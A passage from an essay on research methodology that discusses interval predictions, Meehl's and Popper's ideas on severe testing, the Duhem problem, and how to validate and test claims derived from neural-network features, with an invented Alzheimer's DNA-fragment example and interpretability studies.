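Percentage points are a better unit for the margin here than standard deviations, which Serlin and Lapsley use. Witte and colleagues object to using standard deviations because a standard deviation depends on how well the laboratory controls its conditions, while a theory usually predicts only the difference itself. If a laboratory halves the random variation in its measurements, a difference of 3 percentage points becomes twice as many standard deviations, although nothing about the disease has changed.

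### What to fix before seeing the data

A researcher who chooses the plausible range after seeing an AUROC of 0.50 can raise the score of the failed prediction from 0.32 to 0.70. Moving the prediction's lower limit from 0.74 to 0.50 would turn the failure into a success. Researchers therefore have to say beforehand which result would count against the claim.

They also need to fix the number of people in advance. *Severe Testing* describes a researcher who keeps adding observations until the result is two standard errors from zero. Even if there is no effect, the researcher is certain to get such a result eventually. Checking the data just five times, at even intervals, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

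Many Bayesians disagree with this last point, because a Bayes factor depends only on the observed data, not on why the researchers stopped collecting it. Van Dongen and colleagues accept this for interpreting a finished study, but they think severity belongs at the planning stage, when researchers choose specific, contrasting hypotheses and a sample large enough to make misleading evidence unlikely.

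The usual way to fix these choices in advance is *preregistration*, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that readers can judge severity in Popper's sense without it, by asking whether the predicted result was improbable given background knowledge and whether an accepted rival theory predicted something different. That is true of a single prediction, but readers also need to know how many others the researcher tried, and a dated plan is the simplest way to tell them.

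### From a vague claim to an interval prediction

"Fragment length matters in Alzheimer's disease" could become an interval prediction as follows. All the numbers are invented.

1. **Measure.** The share of DNA fragments in the blood that are shorter than 150 base pairs, in one named region of the genome.
2. **People.** Newly recruited patients, and controls of the same age and sex. One laboratory processes all the blood in random order.
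3. **Plausible range.** Studies of other diseases have found differences between −10 and 10 percentage points.
4. **Smallest difference that matters.** When the laboratory splits one blood sample and handles the halves differently, the results differ by up to 1.5 points. The researchers therefore set the minimum at 2.
5. **Prediction.** Calibration gives a difference of 3 points, with a 95% range of 2 to 4. The researchers predict that patients' share is 2 to 4 points larger, a tolerance of 2.
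6. **Sample size.** The share has a standard deviation of 5 points in each group. With 430 people in each, the standard error of the difference is 0.34, and the prediction has an 80% chance of success if the true difference is 3.
7. **Verdict.** The researchers publish the following rule before they collect any blood.

| Observed difference, in percentage points | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2.56 to 3.44 | Supported, because the whole 90% interval is between 2 and 4 |
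| Below 1.44 or above 4.56 | Refuted, because the whole interval is outside |
| Anything else | Undecided |

The study will refute the prediction more than 99.9% of the time if the disease makes no difference to this share, and about 90% of the time if the true difference is 1 point. Meehl's index would be a poor substitute for this rule because an observed difference of zero would still score 0.81.

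With only 25 people, the 90% interval would extend 3.3 points on each side of the observed difference. That is too wide to fit between 2 and 4, so no result could support the prediction.

The next table compares other claims the researchers could make. The sample sizes give each claim an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is 3 points.

| Claim about the difference | Share of the plausible range allowed | Largest possible Bayes factor | People needed in each group |
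|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 50% | 2 | 35 |
| Above 2 | 40% | 2.5 | 310 |
| 1 to 5 | 20% | 5 | 110 |
| 2 to 4 | 10% | 10 | 430 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 5% | 20 | 1,710 |

Halving the width of a predicted interval doubles the evidence that a successful prediction could provide, but requires four times as many people. A team that can recruit only 110 people per group should predict a difference of 1 to 5 points, because its measurements would be too imprecise to support a prediction of 2 to 4. However, the wider range includes differences small enough to come from how the laboratory handled the blood.

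## If the prediction fails or succeeds, what has been tested?

In the invented study of 860 people, researchers predicted that Alzheimer's patients would have 2 to 4 percentage points more short DNA fragments in one region of the genome. If they found a difference of only 0.3 points, the prediction would be refuted under the rule they had published. But they derived the prediction from a feature, using a label and a calibration, and a mistake in any of these could have produced the wrong number.

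### The Duhem problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis predicts nothing by itself. A prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with *auxiliary assumptions*, which are all the other things that must be true for it to follow. Meehl wrote the structure of a test as

T · A₁ · A₂ · Cₚ · Cₙ → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

The dots mean "and". T is the theory, and the As are auxiliary theories, for example about how an instrument works. Cₚ is the assumption that other things are equal, and Cₙ is the assumption that the experimenters did what they reported. If everything on the left is true, then where we observe O₁ (the disease) we will also observe O₂ (the extra short fragments). If we observe O₁ without O₂, something on the left is false, but we can't tell what by logic alone.

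In Meehl's example, a psychologist has a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. To make students anxious, the psychologist falsely tells them they failed an exam, then judges their wish for company from stories they make up. But an excellent student may not believe the news, or may get angry, and a weak student may be used to failing, so the prediction could fail even if the theory is right. Meehl thought that auxiliary assumptions in psychology were often about as doubtful as the theory itself. Even if five independent assumptions are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

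How much a failed prediction refutes also depends on which claim the researchers meant to test. The laboratory measured the fragments without using the network, so testing the claim that people like these differ by 2 to 4 points requires few other assumptions, mainly that the measurements and diagnoses were right. A result of 0.3 points is strong evidence against that claim. Testing the broader claim, that the disease changes fragment length and that the network had learned this, requires more assumptions.

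### From the feature to the blood sample

| Assumption | What a failure looks like | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE found a feature that the network really has | SAEs with other random seeds contain nothing similar | Retrain the SAE, and look for the same information with a probe |
| The label is right | The activation follows something that usually accompanies length, such as methylation | Shorten DNA sequences on a computer, keep their methylation the same, and see whether the activation changes |
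| The network learned about the disease, not a quirk of its data | Length separates patients from controls in the old samples but not in new ones | Have one laboratory process new samples in random order |
| The calibration holds | The difference has the right direction but the wrong size | Measure activations and fragments in new people, and compare the slopes |
| The assay works | The laboratory misses differences that are certainly there | Give the laboratory mixtures of DNA with known lengths |
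| Other things are equal | The difference appears only in some patients, perhaps because a common drug alters the fragments | Record likely influences beforehand, and compare patients with and without them |

A check isolates one assumption only if its result doesn't depend on the other assumptions. For example, testing an assay on mixtures of known DNA can reveal that the assay is faulty, whether or not the network learned anything. Most of these checks cost less than the main study, and it is best to do them first, before anyone is tempted to explain away a disappointing result.

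The size of the miss also helps identify what went wrong. If the observed difference were 5 points, the most likely problem would be the calibration. A difference near zero is harder to explain by calibration, and suggests that the label is wrong, that the network learned a quirk of its data, or that the claim is false.

### Features that pass one test and fail another

Researchers often check a feature's label by looking at when the feature is active. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines how much this check establishes. It used SAEs trained on two layers of each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each feature's label was the token that most disproportionately came next in the text when the feature was active. The *enrichment* is how many times more often than usual that token came next when the feature was active, and a feature passed if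 its enrichment was above 4.

The researchers first tried the test on 16 deliberately empty features, four for each layer:

- a random direction
- the direction of a strongly enriched feature with its numbers shuffled
- the same direction, unshuffled, with a lot of noise added
- a feature that was hardly ever active

The test rejected all 16 empty features, but they were easy to reject because none scored above 1.2. The original features had scored between 137 and 187 before the researchers shuffled and blurred them. The paper says that this set of empty features "tests little".

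Next, the researchers selected the 150 most enriched features from each layer and ablated them one at a time. If the label described what the feature did, ablation should make the model worse at predicting that token than at predicting other tokens. They counted a feature as supported if the extra damage was more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. Of the 600 features, they couldn't test 195, mostly because the token was too rare in the text they had set aside. (For 118 of these, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", a name that appeared in only one article of the text used for labelling.)

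| | Share supported by ablation |
|---|---|
| 405 strongly enriched features | 0.45 |
| Matched controls, equally active but with other labels | 0.005 |

The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.29 to 0.58, so enrichment is clearly informative about what a feature does. But more than half of the features that passed the enrichment test failed the ablation test.

Some of those failures may be the fault of the ablation test, which is Duhem's problem again. To check the test, the researchers ablated directions that they had calculated should strongly affect a given token. In the smaller model, where ablation supported 40% of the enriched features, the test detected 90% of these directions. The detection rate for ordinary features is probably lower, because the researchers had picked directions likely to have a large effect. In the larger model, removing such a direction often did less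 damage to the chosen token than to others, so this check couldn't validate the test there.

They also tried the opposite intervention, activating a feature where it was normally inactive. Of the 405 features, 65% passed this test, and 70% passed at least one of the two. These higher figures are harder to interpret because the researchers ran no matched controls for activation. Still, they show that failing the ablation test doesn't make a feature irrelevant.

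The researchers committed to their main comparison in advance, but they revised several details after a first run gave 46% against 7%. The original and revised versions lead to the same conclusion, so the revisions probably don't explain the result.

All of this concerns claims about the model. If a feature passes both tests, its label describes its role in the network's predictions. For the fragment-length claim, passing both would support only the first two rows of the chain.

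Another experiment in the paper shows the opposite problem, a test that accepts meaningless mappings. It checked proposed mappings between the activations of protein models of different sizes. The usual test accepted 12 of 15 meaningless mappings, because one of its two scores measures how similar the models' activations are overall and ignores the mapping. When the researchers instead changed one model's activations and checked whether the mapped change had the same effect in the other model, they rejected all 15.

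### Genes that vary together

The assumption that a network has learned about the world rather than a quirk of its data failed in two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT. Posner and colleagues relied on evidence of this failure, and the original studies show how researchers found it.

Biologists want to know which genes regulate which others. This is hard to tell from ordinary data, because two genes can be active in the same cells without either affecting the other. Turning one gene down and recording which others change gives better evidence.

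*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used such experiments to test attention weights, which describe how much a network draws on one gene when it processes another. Some researchers had read these weights as a map of which genes regulate which. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which genes would change in a leukaemia cell line.

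| Basis for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention weights | 0.70 |
| Ordinary correlation between the two genes | 0.70 |
| How much each gene varies between cells | 0.88 |
| Three simple properties of each gene, including its variation | 0.895 |
| The same three properties plus attention weights | 0.895 |

Ranking genes by how much they vary does much better than using the attention weights, although the weights look informative on their own. This ranking is the same whichever gene the experimenter turns down, so it contains no information about regulation. Adding the attention weights to the three simple properties changed the AUROC by −0.0004, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.

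Kendiukhov also ranked 324 parts of Geneformer by how well their attention weights matched known regulation. Removing the top 50 made no significant difference to the predictions, while removing 20 random ones lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697. In a second type of cell, attention weights did predict better than correlation (0.75 versus 0.66), but a gene's variation still did better, at 0.87.

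*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, also by Kendiukhov, tested whether SAE features contain what the attention weights lack. Ablating a feature in Geneformer typically disturbed the genes matching its label more than twice as much as other genes, which means many of the labels described the model well. Kendiukhov then examined cells in which experimenters had turned down one of 48 transcription factors (proteins that regulate other genes). The features that responded matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48, or about 6%. The goal was at least 30%, well above the upper end of the 95% interval for that result, which is about 17%.

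The poor result might have come from training the SAE only on leukaemia cells, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The new SAE succeeded for 5 of the 48 factors, but these didn't include any of the original three, which suggests that chance played a large part. Kendiukhov concludes that the fault lies in Geneformer, not in the SAE.

That check deals with one auxiliary assumption but leaves others untested. The database of known targets is incomplete, so some responses that counted as wrong may have been right. The study also had no positive control, such as a network known to represent regulation, to show what success would look like. When the experimenters turned down a gene, only 2.5 features responded on average, so the test had few responses to assess.

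Still, results from different methods support the same conclusion. Posner and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, where such models predicted the effects of changing a gene no better than simpler methods. One faulty assumption is unlikely to explain all three results, though Kendiukhov's two studies share some data and the same database. Vafa and colleagues' orbit experiment is a similar case from physics. A biologist who finds a feature labelled with a gene's targets should therefore expect the targets to vary together, but not necessarily to change when someone turns the gene down.

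### SeqMaestro's reliability checks

Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, built some checks of this kind into a system that proposes hypotheses about DNA and RNA. SeqMaestro doesn't look inside a large network. It fits simple models, such as small decision trees, to features that people can read. Some of these are short sequences of letters, and others are small programs that a language model writes. The system cuts each model down to its ten most important features, then examines those features in three ways:

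1. **Stability.** Does the same feature appear when the system uses random subsets of the data?
2. **Association.** Is the feature related to the outcome by itself?
3. **Necessity.** Does the model become less accurate without the feature?

One application concerned a chemical mark that keeps genes switched off. When a cell copies its DNA, the mark is diluted, and it returns to some places sooner than others. The system had to use the DNA at each place to predict whether the mark would return early or late. A small decision tree reached an AUROC of 0.839 on 1,158 stretches of DNA that it hadn't seen. The researchers kept neighbouring stretches together when they split the data for training and testing, so the tree couldn't do well just by recognising the neighbours of its training examples.

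The stability check, like the bootstrap selection in the Alzheimer's study, would catch many features that depend on a few unusual cases. The necessity check is less reliable because two features may carry the same information. If a model uses both the mean and the median fragment length, removing either one may not hurt its performance, even if length matters a lot. A quirk that runs through the whole dataset could also pass all three checks. The checks are a sensible way to decide which hypotheses to pursue, which is how Saveliev and colleagues present them, but they can't replace new data from another source.

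### Heads I win, tails you lose

Researchers often say in advance that a successful prediction will support their theory, then blame an auxiliary assumption when the prediction fails. Meehl wrote in 1978 that this looked like a blatant violation of Popper's rules and resembled the "heads I win, tails you lose" game that astrologers supposedly play.

In *Heads I win, tails you lose?* (2015), Mayo objects that it can be perfectly logical to treat a passed test as good evidence for an effect but a failed one as hardly any evidence against it. This happens when a test has little chance of detecting the effect even if it exists. Mayo's example is the 1919 eclipse. The measurements were so imprecise that if they had shown no shift in the stars, astronomers would have blamed the difficulty of seeing such a small effect, and Mayo thinks they would have been right.

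In the invented leaf study, with 20 dead trees and 20 survivors, the researcher has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 30 pores per square millimetre. If there is no difference, the chance of a significant result in that direction is 2.5%. A success is therefore about 13 times as probable if the difference exists as if it doesn't, and a failure is still about 0.7 times as probable. However, the observed difference would have to be at least 38 pores per square millimetre to be significant, so a success would support the direction of the difference but exaggerate its size.

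Doubtful auxiliary assumptions create a similar imbalance. In the next table, a claim has a 50% probability before the test and depends on five independent assumptions. The prediction is certain to succeed if the claim and all five assumptions are true. Otherwise, it has a 5% chance of succeeding.

| Probability of each assumption | Probability of the claim after a failure | Probability of the claim after a success |
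|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | 81% |
| 90% | 29% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 95% |

When the assumptions are as weak as those in the top row, a failed prediction hardly lowers the claim's probability, but a successful one raises it a lot. Meehl accepted this point and defended the practice for risky numerical predictions. If a theory and its auxiliary assumptions are both badly wrong, it would be a strange coincidence if their errors cancelled and gave the right number.

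This defence works only for risky predictions. If the prediction gave only the direction of an effect, with a 50% chance of success when something is wrong, a success would raise the probability of the claim in the top row from 50% to only 54%. The defence also works only if the test was insensitive. The researchers chose a sample of 860 people to make the study able to settle the question, so they can't say afterwards that it was too small.

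### When a failed claim deserves a repair

Scientists sometimes rescue a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, and sometimes they are right to do so. In the 1840s, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and soon found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet didn't exist.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished a theory's *hard core* from the *protective belt* of assumptions around it. When a prediction fails, supporters revise those assumptions and keep the core. Meehl adopted this strategy, but according to *Appraising and Amending Theories*, he thought it was justified only for a theory with "money in the bank", meaning a record of correctly predicting things that would otherwise have been very surprising. Near misses also count toward that record if the predictions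 were narrow enough.

By that standard, the claim about fragment length has a weak track record. Its main success so far is an AUROC of 0.78 in 25 people, a value nobody had predicted. If a careful study then found a difference of 0.3 points instead of 2 to 4, lowering confidence in the claim would be more sensible than looking for excuses. Researchers would have more reason to stand by a theory that had already predicted several such differences correctly.

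A good repair must also lead to new predictions, some of which succeed, and draw on the theory's central ideas instead of an unrelated addition. For example, the researchers might discover that half the blood samples had stood too long before processing, letting white blood cells break open and release long pieces of DNA. If so, the difference should be about 3 points in promptly processed samples, and delayed samples from both patients and controls should contain more long fragments. Both predictions could fail. Saying that the difference exists only in women from one clinic is a poor repair, unless there is a reason to expect it and someone confirms it in new patients. Meehl called this kind of selective adjustment gerrymandering.

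A claim can also survive testing because it has been weakened. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* discusses the *vacuous repair*, a term from research on automated mathematics. A system that fails to prove a conjecture may weaken it until it is trivially true, while it still looks like the original. The paper compares this to a scientific model that replaces every possible state of a system with zero. Such a model predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed a standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems despite describing none of them. Weakening a prediction from "2 to 4 points" to "fragment length matters in some way" would be a repair of this kind.

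These guidelines leave a lot to judgment. Rubin (2025) notes that Lakatos's approach can deal with causal theories, but only by admitting that no result logically refutes them. Some researchers combine it with Popper's approach by provisionally accepting that other things are equal, so that a failed prediction counts as a refutation. Rubin finds this problematic, but it seems reasonable to judge a result by a fixed rule in this way as long as researchers have checked the main auxiliary assumptions and name the ones they take for granted.

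### What a success has to beat

If the study of 860 people had found a difference of 3 points, that would be good evidence that the difference exists, but not that the network helped predict it. The researchers might have made an equally good prediction without the network. In the single-cell studies, for instance, attention weights looked useful until someone compared them with a simple ranking of genes.

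To give the feature credit, researchers need to compare its prediction with others that they fixed before seeing the results.

| Competing prediction | How to obtain it | What it means if it does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Take equally active features at random, and label and calibrate them in the same way | The procedure produces successful predictions from almost any feature |
| A simple baseline | Use a basic statistic, such as the average difference across all regions in earlier data | The data were enough, without the network |
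| Existing literature | Ask specialists who haven't seen the readout to predict the difference from published research | The feature repeated what people already knew |

With 20 random features and the chosen one, the researchers could rank all 21 predictions by how far they missed. If the chosen feature were no better than the others, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of coming closest. But all the predictions have to concern the same quantity. A random feature labelled "methylation" may not lead to any prediction about fragment length, and leaving such features out would make it easier for the chosen feature to come closest.

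The Alzheimer's team compared fragment length with methylation and cell types, but it didn't report results for random features. It would also be hard to show that the feature added anything to the existing literature, since the team drew on cancer research. A specialist might have suggested the same measurements for Alzheimer's disease without any network. The feature would deserve more credit if it led to a prediction that the specialist would have got wrong, such as a larger difference in a region that earlier research gave no reason to examine.

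## Is a numerical prediction too much to ask?

A prediction such as "2 to 4 percentage points more short fragments" requires a calibrated feature, a reliable assay and, in the invented study, 860 people. A researcher who has just found a promising feature may have none of these. Some methodologists think asking for numbers so early is a mistake, and others doubt that the study of people will ever be ready for exact theories.

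### Are people too complicated?

In the blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with Meehl that more data make a physicist's theory harder to defend and a psychologist's easier. But he rejects the remedy of asking psychologists for strong, physics-like models. He regards formal models of behaviour such as prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles, as gross oversimplifications that guide our thinking but won't fit reality. He would rather build the best model he can, then replace it once he has gathered enough data to build a better one.

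A commenter named Zach objected that models in every field are simplifications, and asked what lies between a null hypothesis of zero and a physics-like model. Gelman replied that too many things go on in a person's head for physics-like models to work, and recommended the kinds of statistical models in his textbooks.

This is a good argument against expecting a few exact laws of behaviour, but a weak one against numerical predictions. Gelman's own models estimate how large effects are, and he can discover that one has failed only by comparing its predictions with data. In *It's not so hard to move away from hypothesis testing* (2017), he describes modelling things directly instead of setting up discrete hypotheses. Such a model could predict a difference of 2 to 4 points in the next group of patients without any theory of Alzheimer's disease, and the margin Serlin and Lapsley recommend would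 allow for the model being slightly wrong.

Even a dubious theory about people can yield a rough number. *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* (Lykken, 1968) discusses the psychologist Sapolsky's theory that some psychiatric patients unconsciously believe in conception through the mouth, which leads them to develop eating disorders and to see frogs in inkblots. Sapolsky predicted only that the two would be associated, and they were. Of 31 patients who saw frogs, 19 had eating disorders, compared with 5 of 31 who saw none.

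Lykken then guessed at the quantities the theory left out. Suppose half of the patients who saw frogs held the belief, half of those believers had eating disorders, and the non-believers had them at the usual rate of 16%. The theory would then predict a rate of about 33% among patients who saw frogs. The observed rate of 61% was significantly higher, so the result that confirmed the directional prediction was too large for the theory under these assumptions. Lykken made his guesses after seeing the data, so they don't settle whether the theory is right, but Sapolsky could have made similar ones beforehand.

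### Describing before testing

Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, argue that psychologists often try to test claims too early. Researchers who register a study in advance usually have to state an expected effect size. Many don't know how strong their manipulation is or how much their measure varies, so they enter a conventional "medium" effect of half a standard deviation. That number didn't come from the theory, so a miss wouldn't count against the theory, even though the number looks like a risky prediction.

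Scheel and colleagues want researchers to first work out what their concept covers, how to measure it, what causes what, and where the claim should stop applying. Their main example is research on *kama muta*, the feeling of being moved or touched. The researchers began with interviews, diaries and historical texts, then developed a questionnaire and validated it in 19 countries. They supposed that the feeling arises when a close relationship suddenly intensifies. But people also seemed to have it while listening to music alone, so the researchers revised the claim to require only that a relationship become salient. A precise prediction at the start would have tested a claim they later gave up.

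Most newly found features are at this early stage. A researcher can do some of the exploration on a computer, by lengthening a DNA fragment one base pair at a time and plotting the feature's activation. However, the curve describes the network, so somebody still has to measure real fragments.

Calin-Jageman (2022), in *Better Inference in Neuroscience*, advises neuroscientists to test less and estimate more. They would use significance tests only when they have derived a quantitative prediction and can say what would count against it. Otherwise, they can report the size of the effect with its interval.

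This seems right for most features, as long as the exploration eventually leads to a test. Otherwise, a team could protect a vague claim forever by saying it isn't ready to test it. Scheel and colleagues see exploration as groundwork for testing, and suggest first strengthening the weakest link between the theory and the test. A team that can't say which link it is working on may just be putting off the test.

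### Claiming only to rank hypotheses

Many people who use features this way claim only to find hypotheses worth testing. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) has a "hypothesis generation" phase that ranks SAE features by how much they help classify texts. It fits the classifier repeatedly, using between 16 and 256 features, and favours features that consistently rank high. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* uses "hypothesis" to mean the label that a language model writes for a selected feature, although such labels don't usually specify what result would refute them.

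A ranking needs less evidence than a claim about a disease, but it still implies that hypotheses near the top are true more often than the rest. Suppose 5% of all hypotheses are true, but 20% of the top-ranked ones are. A laboratory that can run 20 experiments would then find about four true hypotheses by following the ranking and about one by choosing at random. The ranking would be very useful even though four out of five top-ranked hypotheses were false.

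The laboratory could test the ranking by running some experiments on top-ranked candidates and others on randomly chosen ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 5%, it would need about 75 experiments of each kind. That is realistic for headlines or edits to yeast DNA, but not for clinical trials.

Keeping only the features that predict best may also discard some that have large causal effects but explain little of the variation, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* warns.

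### Eight directions at once

A researcher who can't predict a number can still test a claim by predicting the direction of several results, which Lykken called multiple corroboration. Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, defends this approach, which the psychologist Andre Kukla had also supported. Leventhal blames the weak evidence on directional predictions, not on significance tests, and points out that a typical study is complex enough to test several such predictions. If all or most of them are right, the theory gains reasonable support.

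In a very large study, a worthless theory has an even chance of predicting each direction correctly. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of getting all eight right is 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256. Requiring only "most" to be right makes a lucky success more likely, since the chance of getting at least seven right is about 1 in 28.

Lykken warned in a footnote that such tests are seldom independent, because they often share a sample and supplementary assumptions. Suppose a theory predicts that patients will do worse than controls on eight memory tests. If the patients are older or more tired, they will probably do worse on most of the tests anyway. The table gives the chance that all eight differences are in the predicted direction when only background causes affect the scores, assuming that the differences follow bell curves and every pair is equally correlated.

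| Correlation between any two differences | Chance that all eight go the predicted way | Equivalent number of independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 256 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 33 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 9 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 4 | 2 |

The third row is the same problem as comparing eight people's heights with the height of a ninth person. Any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5 because both involve the ninth person. The eight people are all taller only if the ninth is the shortest, which happens one time in nine.

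A mixed pattern is much less likely to occur by chance. With the same correlation of 0.5, background causes would produce four particular increases and four particular decreases only about once in 630 attempts. So if a fragment-length feature gives any reason to expect more short fragments in some regions of the genome and fewer in others, the researcher should predict both.

Another of Lykken's proposals, *constructive replication*, also helps. A second team receives only the claim from the first and chooses its own patients, measurements and analysis. The two results then don't share a sample or a laboratory, although the same background cause could still produce both.

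Researchers also have to count every attempt. Meehl (1990) gives an example in which a true theory succeeds in 84% of its published tests and a completely false one in 74%, because researchers drop unpromising pilot studies and journals publish few negative results. Meehl says the true theory depends on two auxiliary assumptions, each 85% likely, but his calculation seems to include only one. Including both lowers the true theory's success rate to about 79%, which makes the gap even smaller.

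### Orderings, peaks and rough values

In 1978, Meehl recommended that when a theory can't supply an exact number, researchers predict a range, an ordering, the shape of a curve or the position of its peak.

Predicting an order quickly becomes riskier as the number of groups grows. Five groups have 120 possible orders, so guessing the right one is about as hard as guessing seven independent directions correctly. But a background cause can also produce the predicted order. If the groups are five stages of a disease and the patients get older from one stage to the next, anything that rises with age will follow that order.

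Orderings and peaks are useful predictions for features because they don't depend on units. Suppose a feature's activation is highest when two binding sites are 30 base pairs apart. If the activation rises whenever binding does, even unevenly, binding should also be strongest at 30. A researcher could therefore predict a peak between 25 and 35 without calibrating the feature. If every distance from 10 to 110 was equally plausible beforehand, the prediction would succeed by luck one time in ten.

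Meehl's example of a predicted shape is Wien's law, from the early history of quantum theory. According to the law, measurements of the radiation from a hot cavity, suitably rescaled, should fall on a single curve whatever the temperature. Physicists couldn't derive a formula for the curve from the theory, but they could see from a graph that the points fell on one curve.

Meehl was also willing to work with rough values. He conjectured that a single dominant gene predisposes people to schizophrenia, so about half of a patient's brothers and sisters should carry it. If some sign on a psychological test appears in 70% of carriers and 10% of other people (invented figures), it should appear in about 40% of these siblings. Meehl expected both rates to be biased and accepted a rough average from several groups. Geneticists have since found that schizophrenia involves many genes, most with small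 effects, so his theory was probably wrong, but it made predictions that could show this.

Meehl's preferred safeguard was *consistency tests*, which check whether quantities estimated in different ways fit together as the theory requires. Of 600 simulated samples, 228 produced at least one seriously wrong estimate. Four consistency tests flagged all 228, along with 36 of the good samples. A researcher could calibrate a feature with two SAEs and a probe, and distrust the predicted difference if the three results disagreed. This check wouldn't reveal an error in the data that all three used.

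### Exact numbers without a theory

Meehl thought an accurate numerical prediction was strong evidence for a theory because a false theory would be unlikely to produce one. This argument is less convincing for neural networks, because a network trained on enough examples can give accurate numbers for similar cases by interpolating between those examples. A claim based on one of the network's features might therefore produce the same numbers even if the claim is false.

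Popper's severity formula can account for this if the network's prediction is part of the background knowledge. In the fragment-length example, the prediction of 2 to 4 points scored 0.90 because its probability given background knowledge alone was only 0.05. Suppose the network, trained on thousands of similar patients, already predicts a difference of 3 points, and its past record makes a result between 2 and 4 points 90% likely. The claim then adds almost no risk, and its score falls to (0.95 − 0.90) / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.03, even though the range is as narrow as before.

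Vafa and colleagues, whose network predicted orbits accurately but gave nonsensical forces, found a similar problem in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. These networks nearly always chose a legal next move. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to have learned little about the board beyond what they needed to choose legal moves.

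A network that predicts more accurately may represent the mechanism less well. In *From Kepler to Newton*, the transformer that had learned the shape of the orbit predicted positions more accurately than the one that had learned the force, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who compared only their errors would choose the one that represents the force less well. *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of the world.

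### Predicting where the claim and the network disagree

*From Kepler to Newton* speculates that a force-based model would do better in situations unlike its training data, but doesn't test this. Popper's and Meehl's reasoning does imply that an accurate numerical prediction is stronger evidence when interpolation couldn't easily produce it.

One way to do this is to predict outside the training conditions. In the leaf example, suppose the training trees had 100 to 300 pores per square millimetre, and the claim is that every extra 50 pores multiply the odds of death by 1.5. If 40% of trees with 300 pores die, the claim implies that 60% of trees with 400 pores will die under the same conditions. The training data included no such trees, and the network's output might level off at 45%. With 200 trees, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish 60% from 45%. A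 result of 60% would support the claim in a way that no number of trees within the training range could.

New data don't always test a prediction under new conditions. Patients from another hospital, for example, may differ so little from the training patients that the network is still interpolating. If the prediction fails at 400 pores, the claim could still hold between 100 and 300, so the researcher should say beforehand what range the claim covers.

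The other way is to look for cases within the usual range where the network and the claim disagree. A network may combine pore density with signs of thin soil, while the claim is that pores matter whatever the soil. For trees with dense pores on deep soil, the network might predict few deaths where the claim implies many. For orbits, a researcher could give a simulated planet a sudden push. A law of force should give the new path immediately, but a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions should go wrong for a while, because those positions come from two orbits.

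Cranmer's team derived a formula for dark matter from a network. The formula was more accurate than the network on dense halos that the team had left out of training, so it did more than reproduce the network's predictions.

If a claim and a network make the same prediction in every case anyone can observe, the claim may still be a useful summary of the network, since people can understand and remember it. But in that case, successful predictions can't show that it is more than a summary.

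### Which prediction suits which stage

| Situation | Suitable prediction |
|---|---|
| New feature, label not yet checked | None about the world; a ranking of hypotheses, or estimates with intervals |
| Label checked, no calibration | A mixed pattern of directions, an ordering, or the position of a peak |
| Calibrated feature and a reliable assay | An interval, preferably for cases where the network predicts something else |
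| An equation or bound from physics or mathematics | Exact values or limits, including in extreme cases |

Fields differ in how quickly they can move down this table. Molecular biologists can often change a DNA sequence and measure the result within weeks, so they have little reason to stop at predicting a direction. Medical researchers usually have to wait for patients, and they can often justify no more than an interval based on earlier data. In social science, where background correlations are common and theories are loose, a mixed pattern tested in a randomised experiment may be better evidence than a narrow range in a survey. Trafimow (2023), in *The power of directional predictions in psychology*, also points out that the value of a directional prediction depends on how obvious it is. If everyone already expects patients to do worse on a memory test, correctly predicting that result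 does little to support a theory.
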